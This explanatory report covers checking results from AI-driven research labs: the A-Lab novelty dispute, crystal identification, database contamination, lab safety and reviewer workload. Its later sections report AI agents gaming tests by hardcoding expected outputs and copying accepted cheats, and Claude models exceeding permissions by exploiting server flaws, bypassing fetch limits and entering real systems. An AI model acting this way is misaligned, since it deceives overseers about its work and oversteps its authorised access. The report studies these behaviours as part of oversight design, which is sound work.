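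Some logs are also easier to check than others. The work of *DiscoveryAgent*, a system that saves structured records at each stage, was easier to audit than that of other systems, according to its 2026 paper. Checking can be slow without such records. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) reports that reviewers of an earlier AI Scientist spent hours tracing one contradictory result, which took nearly as much effort as the original research.

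Outsiders often have no logs to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveyed 24 systems and found that developers had released the code for 83% of them and stated the number of attempts and how results were selected for 67%. They had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to verify this information for only 38%.

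## Checking a finding against the physical world

Statistical controls limit how often chance produces a false finding, but they don't help if software misidentifies the crystal in every sample. Catching that kind of error requires comparing the finding with evidence from outside the system that produced it. How long this takes depends on the field.

### What a check costs

Mathematical findings are the easiest to check. If an agent writes a proof in a formal language, a proof checker such as Lean can test every step, often within minutes. However, *Autonomous Research Agents* points out that Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. A person still has to read the statement, though not the proof. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the formal version has "odd numbers" in place of "primes".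 Lean will accept a proof of that trivial statement.

To check a predicted material, a chemist has to make it and then identify what came out of the furnace. In Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab*, Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, says this sometimes takes two weeks, and sometimes a chemist has nothing to show after six months.

Checking a finding takes even longer in medicine. Zitnik and colleagues describe biomedical feedback as sparse, delayed and noisy, and each test as only partly informative. If a drug fails in a two-year trial, for example, the idea behind it may be wrong, but the dose may also have been too low or the patients too ill to benefit. Reis-Filho and Chang add that a treatment changes the system the model is meant to predict.

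The time and resources each check requires determine how a loop can search. At one minute per check, a single computer can test 10,000 candidates in a week. At about 21 experiments a day, the rate of its first campaign, the A-Lab would need 16 months. Where checks require almost no time or resources, a program can generate large numbers of wrong answers and keep the few that pass. Zitnik and colleagues credit this approach with progress on mathematical problems that had been open for decades. A biomedical loop has room for few wrong guesses and may not learn about them for months.

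### Forty-one compounds in 17 days

In late 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The targets were crystals that calculations predicted to be stable. The team took them from the Materials Project, a public database of known and predicted materials, and cross-checked them against predictions from Google DeepMind.

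Software trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make each target. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours and measured each product with an eight-minute X-ray scan. A neural network identified the crystals in the sample, and a second program checked the result by fitting the X-ray pattern. If the target made up less than half of the product, another algorithm suggested a new recipe.

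Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon criticised the analysis on social media, then joined Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton to examine it in full. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), covers 43 compounds, including two that the A-Lab team had finished by hand, and concludes that none was new. The A-Lab team had classed 36 of the 43 as full successes, but the critics found at least one of four errors in 35 of those.

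| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fitted model matches the measured pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The identification is correct, but the compound was already known | 3 |

### How a known crystal can pass for a new one

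The fitting method is called Rietveld refinement. Software assumes a crystal structure, calculates the X-ray pattern it should produce, and adjusts details such as the crystal's dimensions until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. A common measure of the remaining mismatch is:

R = 100 × √(sum of w × (measured − calculated)² ÷ sum of w × measured²)

The weight w gives more influence to more precise measurements. A low R means the assumed structure could have produced the pattern, but another structure might fit just as well.

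In an ordered crystal, each position in the repeating pattern holds one particular element, whereas in a disordered one, two metals share the same set of positions at random. The Materials Project lists only ordered structures, because the usual calculations cannot represent a position that is three-quarters magnesium and one-quarter nickel. The database may therefore contain an ordered version of a known disordered compound that looks like a material nobody has made.

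Ordering of the atoms in a compound often adds only weak peaks to its X-ray pattern. Suppose the measured intensities at three angles are 100, 40 and 1. The known disordered compound should give 100, 40 and 0, and the predicted ordered one 100, 40 and 2. With equal weights, the misfit R is about 0.9% for both. A program that tries only the ordered structure will get an excellent fit and report success.

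Tin and antimony are especially hard to tell apart with X-rays. X-rays scatter from electrons, and a tin atom has 50 while an antimony atom has 51, so swapping them barely changes the pattern. One A-Lab target was Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, with the tin and antimony in an ordered arrangement. Chemists had reported the disordered version in the 1980s as Pb₂SnSbO₆.₅, the same formula divided by two. Leeman and colleagues could explain the A-Lab's measurements with this known compound and some tin oxide.

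In other cases, the measurements were evidence against the predicted order. For Mg₃MnNi₃O₈, ordering should raise one peak from 33% to 59% of the height of the strongest peak, but the measured peak was much lower than the one in the A-Lab's fitted model.

The ordered form of Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds finished by hand, should produce an extra peak that was missing from the data. The size of the crystal's repeating unit suggests what the team had made instead. Its edge measures 4.2140 ångströms in magnesium oxide and 4.1718 in nickel oxide, and random mixtures of the two fall in between, roughly in proportion. The A-Lab's structure file gave 4.2031:

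nickel share = (4.2140 − 4.2031) ÷ (4.2140 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.26

About one metal atom in four was nickel, as the formula requires. The sample had the intended composition, but it was most likely a random mixture of two oxides that chemists had studied for years.

Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, which lowered the quality of the data, and they don't claim that their own fits are definitive. But the A-Lab team had the burden of proof, and a pattern is not evidence of a discovery if known compounds explain it as well as a new one does.

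### The authors' reply

Ceder replied in December 2023 with additional data. According to Chemistry World (2024), he accepted that a person could fit the patterns better but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. VentureBeat reported that some of the new data showed the samples contained the right ingredients. That evidence could not settle the dispute, because an ordered compound, its disordered version and a mixture of simpler compounds can all contain the same elements in the same proportions.

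The formal reply did not appear until January 2026 (Dairaghi, 2026, *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*). In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes. They then refitted the patterns by hand, and outside reviewers checked the work. The team confirmed 36 of the 40 and judged the other four inconclusive, so the corrected total is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%. (These are not the same 36 compounds as in the table of errors.) The team also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

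Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues state in the corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023) that each of the 36 patterns can be fitted satisfactorily only if the target is included. They count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, which explains much of the remaining disagreement. A random mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides is a success if the task was to make a certain composition with a certain framework, but it is not a new compound.

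The correction effectively concedes the critics' main point, that the A-Lab had not shown it had discovered new materials. It doesn't concede that half of the fits were too poor to identify the product. There is reasonable evidence that the robots made most of their targets in the looser sense, although the original team did the manual check. Some readers still haven't taken the correction into account. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) presents the A-Lab as a cautionary tale, but a few paragraphs later it praises Szymanski and colleagues' 2023 work in an autonomous laboratory for finding "previously unreported inorganic compounds".

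### Predicted, made, new and useful

There is a similar argument about GNoME, the Google DeepMind system that predicted 2.2 million new crystals in 2023. People often call these crystals discoveries, a word that can refer to four different achievements.

| Status | What someone has to show |
|---|---|
| Predicted | Calculations indicate that the crystal is stable |
| Synthesised | Someone has made it, and known crystals do not explain the measurements equally well |
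| New | Nobody had reported it before, including in a disordered form |
| Useful | It does something better or more cheaply than existing materials |

Nearly all of GNoME's crystals have only been predicted, not made. *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI in materials research, reports that AI had predicted millions of structures by the time of publication, while laboratories had made several hundred.

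In Materials Square's *Boffins deem Google DeepMind's material discoveries shallow*, researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara argue that GNoME's predictions lack novelty and practical use, and DeepMind replies that the system greatly expanded the pool of known materials and that laboratories have made many of them. According to 404 Media, DeepMind deliberately included candidates that put different elements into known structures.

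The two sides are partly discussing different claims in the table. A successful synthesis supports DeepMind's claim that GNoME can predict stable crystals, but it doesn't show that the crystal is useful, or that it is new if the laboratory had made it before GNoME predicted it. Leeman and colleagues also noticed ordered versions of known disordered compounds in the small part of GNoME's database that they examined. Nobody can say how many of the 2.2 million crystals are new until someone checks a proper sample for this problem.

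Smaller projects discover far fewer materials than they predict. Dairaghi describes a search by Joseph Montoya's team at the Toyota Research Institute in which screening used about $2.50 of electricity for each compound identified. The team chose six candidates to make and reported one new crystal, a compound of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen.

### Did the procedure run as recorded?

The A-Lab dispute was hard to follow partly because "confirmed" could mean several things. Full validation has to show that the procedure ran as recorded, that someone read the measurement correctly, that the finding is new, that the proposed explanation holds, and that another laboratory gets the same result. The tin compound could pass all of these tests except novelty.

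Software can already do much of the first check. A balance records how much powder it dispensed, and a furnace logs its temperature. Szymanski and colleagues report that the A-Lab's stations had an average exception rate of 3.9% over a year and a half, though this can include only detected faults.

Even an accurate log of the ingredients can differ from what ends up in the sample. In the A-Lab's attempts to make CaCr₂P₂O₉, the phosphate ingredients evaporated during heating. The robots had weighed out the right amounts, but the heated powder no longer had the intended composition. Measuring the elements in the powder after heating would catch this kind of loss.

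### Is the measurement read correctly?

Ceder's group has since built Dara, a better tool for reading X-ray patterns (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025). Dara lists every combination of known crystals that fits a pattern well and leaves the choice to people or other instruments.

The team tested Dara on 20 mixtures of known powders. With eight-minute scans, Dara identified all 20, while the commercial program Jade identified 18. The team also tested 20 products of real reactions in the A-Lab, which are harder to identify because they often contain leftover ingredients and crystals with unusual compositions. Dara accounted for every peak in 15 patterns, compared with 16 for a human expert and 7 for Jade. The expert had seen Dara's suggestions, so the expert's result was not independent of Dara's. Accounting for every peak is also a weaker test than finding the right crystal, because the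 wrong crystal can also fit the pattern.

Language-model agents are improving quickly at this task. In *Verifiable pXRD*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 simulated patterns and each crystal's chemical composition. GPT-5.6 Sol found the correct structure for 27% of them without tools, and for 69% with crystallography software and guidance distilled from earlier attempts at other problems. However, each pattern came from a single pure crystal, and at least the first 100 structures were all ordered, so those 100 could not test whether the agents would avoid the most common mistake in the A-Lab's results.

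Real measurements are harder to analyse. *AutoXRD* (Wu and Sun, 2026) tested ten language models on questions and on complete analyses of measured patterns. The average score was 57.8 out of 100, and the best was 81.1. The models were relatively good at deciding whether to accept a finished result but weaker at the fitting itself. Wu and Sun also warn that a wrong model fitted to poor data can have a lower R than an excellent model fitted to precise data, so a laboratory can't rely on a fixed cutoff for R.

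Two other programs, RADAR-PD, described in *Automated multiphase identification and refinement in powder diffraction using mismatch-tolerant machine learning* (2026), and *MatDiffract* (2026), use a fast model to suggest crystals and a slower physical fit to test them. MatDiffract's developers tested it on 875 measured patterns. For now, it makes sense for software to handle the clear cases and send the ambiguous ones to a person. According to Dairaghi, the A-Lab's updated analysis does this.

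### When a second model does the checking

Another AI model can review a finding quickly, but it can miss mistakes caused by a gap it shares with the first model, such as a compound missing from a database that both models use. Suppose the first model produces 100 wrong findings. If the two models' errors are unrelated and the reviewer catches 90% of the wrong findings, 10 remain. If 40 of the 100 come from a shared gap, the reviewer catches none of those and 90% of the other 60, which leaves 46. A third model with the same gap would reduce those 46 only to about 41, while a different kind of measurement that caught 90% of all wrong findings would reduce them to about 5.

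In the A-Lab's original analysis, the fitting program tested only the crystals that the neural network had identified. It could therefore give a good fit to a wrong identification without ever trying the known compound that the network had missed, so agreement between the two programs was not an independent check.

There is less direct evidence on how often language models share errors in laboratory work. *Autonomous Research Agents* reports that the builders of ChemCrow, a 2023 chemistry agent, found GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when grading them. Newer models are far more capable, but a model that lacks information about a compound when proposing an experiment will probably still lack it when reviewing the result. The survey also raises the possibility that the proposing and reviewing models adapt to each other. A system rewarded for passing review may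 learn to produce what the reviewer accepts, whether or not it is true.

The survey ranks checks by how hard they are for the system under test to fool. Formal proof is the hardest to fool, followed by running code against tests, then physical experiments and simulators, and finally a model's own judgement. A laboratory can measure how much a reviewing model adds by testing it on errors the proposing model has made, since errors invented by people may be easier to catch.

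### Is it new?

Software can search databases and papers much faster than people can, but finding no earlier report doesn't prove that none exists. The A-Lab team took targets that the Materials Project marked as theoretical, then removed any composition that appeared in a handbook or in recipes extracted from more than 24,000 publications. Even so, according to the corrected paper, the same or closely related compositions had already been reported for many of the targets.

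A novelty search has to recognise the same compound under different descriptions. A program searching for the text "Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃" would miss "Pb₂SnSbO₆.₅" unless it first reduced both formulas to the same ratio. Reducing formulas would still not connect Mg₃NiO₄ with MgNiO₂, a known compound in the same family of mixtures, because their ratios differ. A better search would also look for compounds with the same framework and similar elements. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material should explain how it differs from the known ones. Such an explanation is harder to automate than a search but much more informative.

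Many published accounts of AI research systems do not describe any check against the physical world. *Autonomous Research Agents* surveyed 24 systems, which mostly do computational research, and found an explanation of how novelty was verified for only 38% of them.

### Does the explanation hold?

A result can be real without supporting the proposed explanation, as in two of the yeast experiments at Chalmers, so the explanation needs its own test. AutoXRD builds such tests into individual steps of its analysis. If an agent attributes a shifted pattern to a calibration error, it must first predict how much the correction will reduce the shift. A better overall fit isn't enough, because the extra adjustment might improve the fit for some other reason.

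Laboratory experiments can do the same for biology. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes agents that designed short strands of DNA to bind to chosen targets. Tests against several targets showed that some strands contained patterns that stuck to many things, so strong binding to the intended target did not mean that a strand was specific to it. The agents found the cause in the sequencing data and switched to other families of strands, which restored selectivity. This is good evidence that agents can revise a mistaken explanation if someone has included a test that can expose the mistake.

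People still did some of this work in the A-Lab campaign. The team blamed slow reactions for 11 of the 17 failed targets, then tested that explanation by regrinding samples and heating them to higher temperatures. Two more targets formed, which supports the explanation for those two. One of them was Mg₃NiO₄, which the critics consider a known mixture, so the test did not settle whether it was new.

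### Does it repeat elsewhere?

A second laboratory can measure the original sample, which tests the first laboratory's instrument and analysis, or make a new one from the recipe, which also tests whether the recipe depends on a particular furnace or batch of powder. Leeman and colleagues reanalysed the A-Lab's published data without measuring or making any samples. Their work is strong evidence about how the A-Lab team interpreted its measurements, but it cannot show whether another laboratory would get the same products.

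Robots can repeat an experiment on the same equipment without help, but independent checks are rare. *Autonomous Research Agents* examined nine closed-loop systems and found only one with an externally validated check inside the loop. That system, a materials-mapping project called CAMEO, predates language-model agents.

The second laboratory should also use a different method. If it analyses its X-ray patterns with the same software and list of known crystals, it may repeat the misidentification. Szymanski and colleagues suggest adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry to future systems. Measuring elemental composition works best on a nearly pure sample, because most methods average over everything in the powder. The A-Lab's 50% threshold was therefore too low for this purpose, although it was adequate for guiding the search towards better recipes.

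As with statistical tests, repeating only the successes takes much less work than the original search. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes, and only 30% produced their targets. A second laboratory could start with one successful recipe for each of the 36 confirmed compounds. At the A-Lab's pace, this would take less than two days, plus the time for better measurements. Repeating only the successes saves much less time in medicine, because a two-year trial takes another two years to repeat even when the procedure is already known.

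## Risks of running with little human review

Nearly all of these checks take a person's time, and a robotic laboratory can keep working before anyone has reviewed its results. Sisson reports that the A-Lab now completes rounds at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. At that speed, a mistake can influence many later experiments before anyone looks at it.

### Errors that return as data

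Suppose a database holds 10,000 records, of which 2% are wrong, and a loop adds another 10,000, of which 10% are wrong. The database then has 1,200 wrong records out of 20,000, or 6%, three times the original share. The loop may then use a model trained on this database to produce the next batch.

How quickly the error rate rises depends on how much error the model passes on. If each batch has an error rate eight percentage points above that of the database it came from, the second batch will have 14% errors and raise the database's error rate to 8.7%. A third will raise it to 10.7%. The rise may be slower with real models, because random errors partly cancel out when a model learns from many records.

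Systematic errors do not cancel out. The A-Lab's 2023 analysis often reported an ordered crystal where a known disordered one could explain the measurements. A model trained on many such records would learn to predict ordered crystals. If its test data came from the same database, repeating the mistake could raise its measured accuracy even as its predictions became less accurate.

The JRC, the European Commission's research service, lists fabricated data among its concerns about AI in science, but the size of the problem is less well established. The documented cases mostly come from single projects. For example, The AI Scientist v2 invented data, and Óptima's software recorded failed measurements as bad results. Neither case shows how contaminated shared scientific databases are.

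The simplest defence is a label on every record stating whether the value is a measurement, a simulation or a prediction, which model version was involved, and whether anyone has checked it. Later users can then leave out unchecked predictions or give them less weight. The label has to be stored in the record itself, because people often copy data between databases without the documentation.

Quarantine goes further by keeping machine-made records out of the main database until they pass a check. In the example above, a check that caught 80% of the wrong records and rejected no correct ones would let through 200 errors. The combined database would then have 400 errors in 19,200 records, or 2.1%. The loop can still use its own quarantined results to choose its next experiment, so it doesn't have to stop and wait for the check. Other groups would train only on the records that had passed.

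Some errors will be found only after a model has been trained on them. Suppose 300 of a model's 20,000 training records turn out to be wrong. Deleting them from the database doesn't change the parameters the model learned from them. Its owner has to retrain it, show that the 300 records made little difference, or warn users. The owner also has to find the predictions the model has made and any other models trained on those predictions. Software can trace these only if each model has a list of its training records and each prediction is labeled with the model version that produced it.

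A correction notice may be too weak when the readers are agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) showed AI agents a teammate's solution to a programming problem that broke the rules. When the solution was labelled as accepted, 96% of the agents copied it. When a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, 68% still copied it. Hiding a withdrawn record from agents and training runs, while keeping a copy for people investigating the error, would therefore be safer. Vaid did not test whether removal works better than a notice.

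Reviewers can estimate a database's error rate by remeasuring a random sample of records. If 10% of the records are wrong, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one error. If 2% are wrong, the chance is only about 45%, so finding no errors in a sample of 30 is weak evidence that a database is accurate.

### Agents that satisfy the measure or exceed their instructions

Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid's 17 experiments tested how it starts and spreads, using programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. Agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. They could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test. Agents that cheated wrote code to return the wrong answer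 that the test expected.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of their work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The main cause was one sentence in the team's instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents in teams not given it cheated in 4 of 68. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

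Catching the cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Rejected entries still contained working code, which gave the next agent a method to copy.

About 80% of the agents in the study ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and the results varied a lot between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating spread weakly between agents that shared only notes. When a fresh agent took over with the notes of one that had seen an accepted cheat, it cheated 39% of the time on a new problem, compared with 32% when the earlier agent had seen an empty record.

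Agents can also go beyond what they have permission to do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case involving its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
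- using link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic reports that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. It has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

Neither study looked at a laboratory loop. Vaid used only programming problems that were impossible to pass honestly, and usually planted the first cheat, so the 94% can't be used to estimate how often a laboratory's agents would cheat. But laboratory loops have many of the same features. They keep a record of earlier experiments, with some automatically scored as successes, and an agent may need a dataset that requires a login. An agent rewarded for a good fit to an X-ray pattern could keep trying crystal structures until one fitted. The nearest laboratory example so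 far is the agent that repeated nearly identical dye mixtures to get a lucky reading, although its instructions did not forbid this.

Showing an agent its score may itself create a risk. Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can teach an agent to pursue a displayed payoff even when this harms its real task. The behavior carried over to kinds of task not used in training.

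A loop has to use some score, but the agent does not have to see every measurement. A laboratory could let it optimise the X-ray fit, measure the sample's composition on a separate instrument, and accept the sample only if the two agree. Vaid recommends the same approach for software, with code having to pass hidden tests before it is accepted. A reviewer should also check the logs to see how the agent got its score. Preventing an agent from exceeding its permissions mostly requires restricting its access, because instructions alone did not prevent the cheating in the programming experiments.

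### Physical hazards

*Safe-SDL* (2026) points out that laboratory safety rules generally assume a person is present to notice trouble and intervene. A chemist who smells solvent will stop work, but a robot will continue unless someone has connected a solvent sensor to its stop control. Language models add a second problem, which *Safe-SDL* calls the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". A model can write a valid command to heat a flask without detecting that the flask is sealed and therefore unsafe to heat.

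In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise such dangers. They used a robot's cameras to record a workbench, a fume hood and a sink, and set 164 tasks at four levels of risk. The right response was to carry on at the lowest level, stop and alert someone at moderate risk, and refuse the task at the highest level. The models had to answer multiple-choice questions, and also identify hazards and write a safe plan in their own words.

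| | People | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 92.0% | 76.4% |
| Overall safety score, open answers | 87.3% | 53.7% |
| Plans that passed | 85.4% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy on moderate- and high-risk tasks | 94.5% | 67.1% |

Models scored 32% lower on average on the open answers, which are closer to what an agent must do in a laboratory. A laboratory that chose a model by its multiple-choice score could therefore overestimate how safe the model is. Stronger models have come out since the test in March 2026 and probably do better. GPT-5.2 helped write the tasks, so its results deserve some caution.

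*LabSafety Bench: Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier test of how well models recognise hazards, assess risks and predict consequences. The test has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios. The paper concludes that the models remained far from reliable enough for safe laboratory work.

Models with better test scores would still need limits that they cannot change. *PUDA* (2026) describes control software in which an agent can choose a named command and fill in its settings, but cannot rewrite the code that drives the equipment. The system checks that the command exists and that the protocol has a valid structure. It can also wait for a person to approve riskier actions, such as applying a voltage, heating a reactor or using up samples.

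A simulation can test a plan before robots carry it out. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) proposes a virtual copy of the laboratory that blocks collisions, overfilled containers and combinations of chemicals known to be hazardous. The copy can block only the hazards its builders included. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes the same point about automatic safety limits in general, and adds that laboratories must measure how often a safety monitor misses a hazard. A camera system that detects 95% of spills will miss two out of 40, and could make the laboratory less safe if staff rely on it and stop watching for spills themselves.

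Reviewers have to catch physical hazards before the action. A log can explain a fire afterwards, but by then the damage is done.

### Misuse and tampering

Someone could also deliberately use a loop to develop something dangerous. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that several models scored above 70% on a test of hazardous chemical knowledge, compared with an expert baseline of 43.3%. Their safeguards were weaker in chemistry than in biology, but even in biology several models refused fewer than half of the requests in one test. Those models are now old, and answering such questions is much easier than making something dangerous, but a robotic laboratory could reduce the practical skill a person needs.

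According to the Florida radio station WDBO, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it could no longer give the assurance about dangerous biological research for its newer models that it had given for earlier ones. It now restricts a wide range of questions about dual-use biology. These restrictions can also block legitimate projects, so a laboratory that studies disease may need approval to use a less restricted model. Users of open-weight models can remove the safeguards altogether.

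*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* argues that laboratories need separate controls for equipment safety and biosecurity. An interlock, a device that physically blocks an unsafe action, can keep a robot from hurting someone but cannot stop an AI agent from giving out a dangerous protocol. Laboratories also need rules about which requests they accept, when a specialist must review a request, and who decides whether to release the results. A laboratory that takes outside orders should review the purpose of the whole campaign, since a single experiment may reveal little about that purpose.

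Someone who can alter a loop's data can change what it does next without touching a robot. A false result might make it abandon a good material, and a changed calibration might make a poor one look excellent. Checksums can expose altered files, but not a value that was false when first recorded. Regular measurements of known samples can show that something is wrong, whether the cause is an intruder or a worn-out lamp. The laboratory should check randomly chosen records, because an intruder who knows which ones it will check can avoid altering them.

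The intruder may also be an AI agent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the testing partner's system was mistakenly connected to it. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions. A laboratory could make a similar mistake by telling an agent it was doing a dry run while its commands went to a real furnace. Before the agent starts, someone should test that dry-run commands can't reach the real equipment.

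### More findings than reviewers can check

Suppose a laboratory produces 200 findings a week, each takes two hours to check, and the reviewers have 60 hours a week between them. They can check 30 findings a week, so the backlog grows by 170. After a year it reaches 8,840 findings, which would take the same reviewers more than five years to clear even if the laboratory produced no new ones. Checking every finding would take 400 hours a week, or ten people working full time. To check all 200 in their 60 hours, the reviewers could spend only 18 minutes on each.

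Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that for about 44%, the main bottleneck had moved over two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

Checking AI output also takes up some of the time that AI saves. Codreanu and colleagues put the average saving at nearly seven hours a week. Hall reports that 89% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a tenth of it checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. A quarter of the average saving is about an hour and three quarters a week.

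The survey recruited scientists through online panels, so it may have overrepresented frequent users of AI. It also covered AI tools in general, whereas a robotic laboratory could leave fewer hypotheses waiting for experiments but more findings waiting for review.

### Where to put the reviewers

The same laboratory could use its 60 hours in several ways. Suppose each finding takes ten steps, which makes 2,000 steps a week, and 100 of these are hazardous or impossible to undo.

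| Kind of review | Weekly work | Best at catching | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 2,000 steps × 5 minutes = 167 hours | Problems in new or very dangerous work | The robots wait and the reviewers tire |
| Hazardous or irreversible steps | 100 steps × 15 minutes = 25 hours | Accidents, dangerous releases and loss of scarce samples | Misses errors in routine steps |
| Random audits | 15 findings × 2 hours = 30 hours | A high overall error rate | Leaves 185 findings unchecked |
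| After the fact | Following up warnings from logs, 5 hours | Patterns across many experiments | Can't undo harm |

The laboratory can't afford to review every step, but it can do the other three, which add up to exactly 60 hours.

Approving every step would also slow the robots. A loop with two-hour rounds can complete 12 a day, but only about five if someone working an eight-hour day must approve each one. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, a researcher approves the limits once for a whole campaign and the agent can then work within them at any hour, which avoids most of this delay.

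Reviewing only the hazardous steps works only if someone has identified them correctly. People should list these steps in advance, because an agent that classified its own steps could mistakenly or deliberately avoid review. The list should also include adding results to a shared database, which is physically harmless but hard to reverse once other groups have trained models on the data.

Random audits are better for estimating the overall error rate than for catching any particular wrong finding. If a laboratory checks 15 findings a week, a wrong finding has only a 7.5% chance of being checked. But after ten weeks the laboratory will have checked 150 findings, and if 15 of those are wrong, the overall error rate is probably between about 5% and 15%. An auditor who checked only the most exciting findings would learn more about those but could not use them to estimate the overall rate. A laboratory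 can do both kinds of audit if it keeps their results separate.

Reviewing after the fact is the only way to look across a very large number of runs, but it can miss incidents for months. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude might have had internet access during security tests, and found three incidents. In August it discovered transcripts the search had missed, including one or more that contained an incident from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The wider search is reassuring, although its second stage relied on a model from the same family as those being checked.

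Good records make later review quicker. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* describes a system that lines up the code for each run with video of the robot and the changing contents of each small container. A scientist can jump to the moment a sample went wrong instead of comparing three separate logs.

Some evidence suggests that review is more effective before work is accepted than after. In one of Vaid's experiments, an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test. Of the agents that saw the warning, 20% cheated when the cheat had not yet been labelled, compared with 82% when it was already recorded as accepted. If laboratory agents behave similarly, a doubtful result should stay in quarantine until someone has checked it, even if a correction would be easy to publish.

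### Is it worse to wait or to be wrong?

The case for putting safeguards first draws on laboratory history. *Safe-SDL* recounts how high-voltage equipment led to electrical safety rules, radioactive materials to radiation protection, and genetic engineering to biosafety levels, and argues that autonomous laboratories need an equally new approach to safety. An article in Issues in Science and Technology (2026) calls for a more deliberate pace in adopting AI across science, citing a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools but only 27% felt adequately trained in them.

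Human review can also do harm by delaying useful results. If a treatment would save 1,000 lives a year, a review that delays it by three months leads to 250 deaths. If there is also a 10% chance of a serious fault that would kill 5,000 people, and the review has a 50% chance of catching it, the review saves 0.1 × 0.5 × 5,000 = 250 lives on average, which equals the number lost to the delay. The review does more harm than good if the chance of a fault is 2%, but is well worth the wait if it is 20%. People who disagree about safeguards often disagree about these probabilities, which nobody can measure well for a new kind of laboratory.

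Robots should be compared with real human researchers, who mislabel bottles, misread scales and get tired. In Sun and colleagues' test, people were wrong on about one in 18 of the moderate- and high-risk tasks. Robots can also keep people away from toxic powders and hot furnaces. A safeguard that sends people back to the bench could therefore increase some risks.

The strength of this argument depends on the experiment. Most loops in materials research make small samples, and a wrong choice wastes some powder and a few hours of furnace time. Asking a person to approve each one would take more resources than it saved. But if a step could injure someone, release something dangerous or use the last of a patient's tissue, no later correction can repair the damage, so it is reasonable to insist on safeguards before autonomy, even if they slow the work noticeably.

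Slowing a loop may also lose less knowledge than the number of missed rounds suggests. At 100 times human speed, the A-Lab would lose as many rounds in a week's stoppage as a researcher could complete in nearly two years. But in the example above, the reviewers could check only 30 of the 200 weekly findings. If the robots produced 100 instead, the reviewers would still check 30, and the laboratory would lose only unchecked findings. The extra findings are worth having if software can reliably pick the best 30 to check, or if the loop learns enough from the unchecked results to make better proposals.

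### Reviewers who agree too easily

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without properly weighing other evidence. The bias is hard to notice when the machine is usually right. If 98 out of 100 findings are correct, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it will be right 98% of the time, and their approval record will look much like a careful reviewer's.

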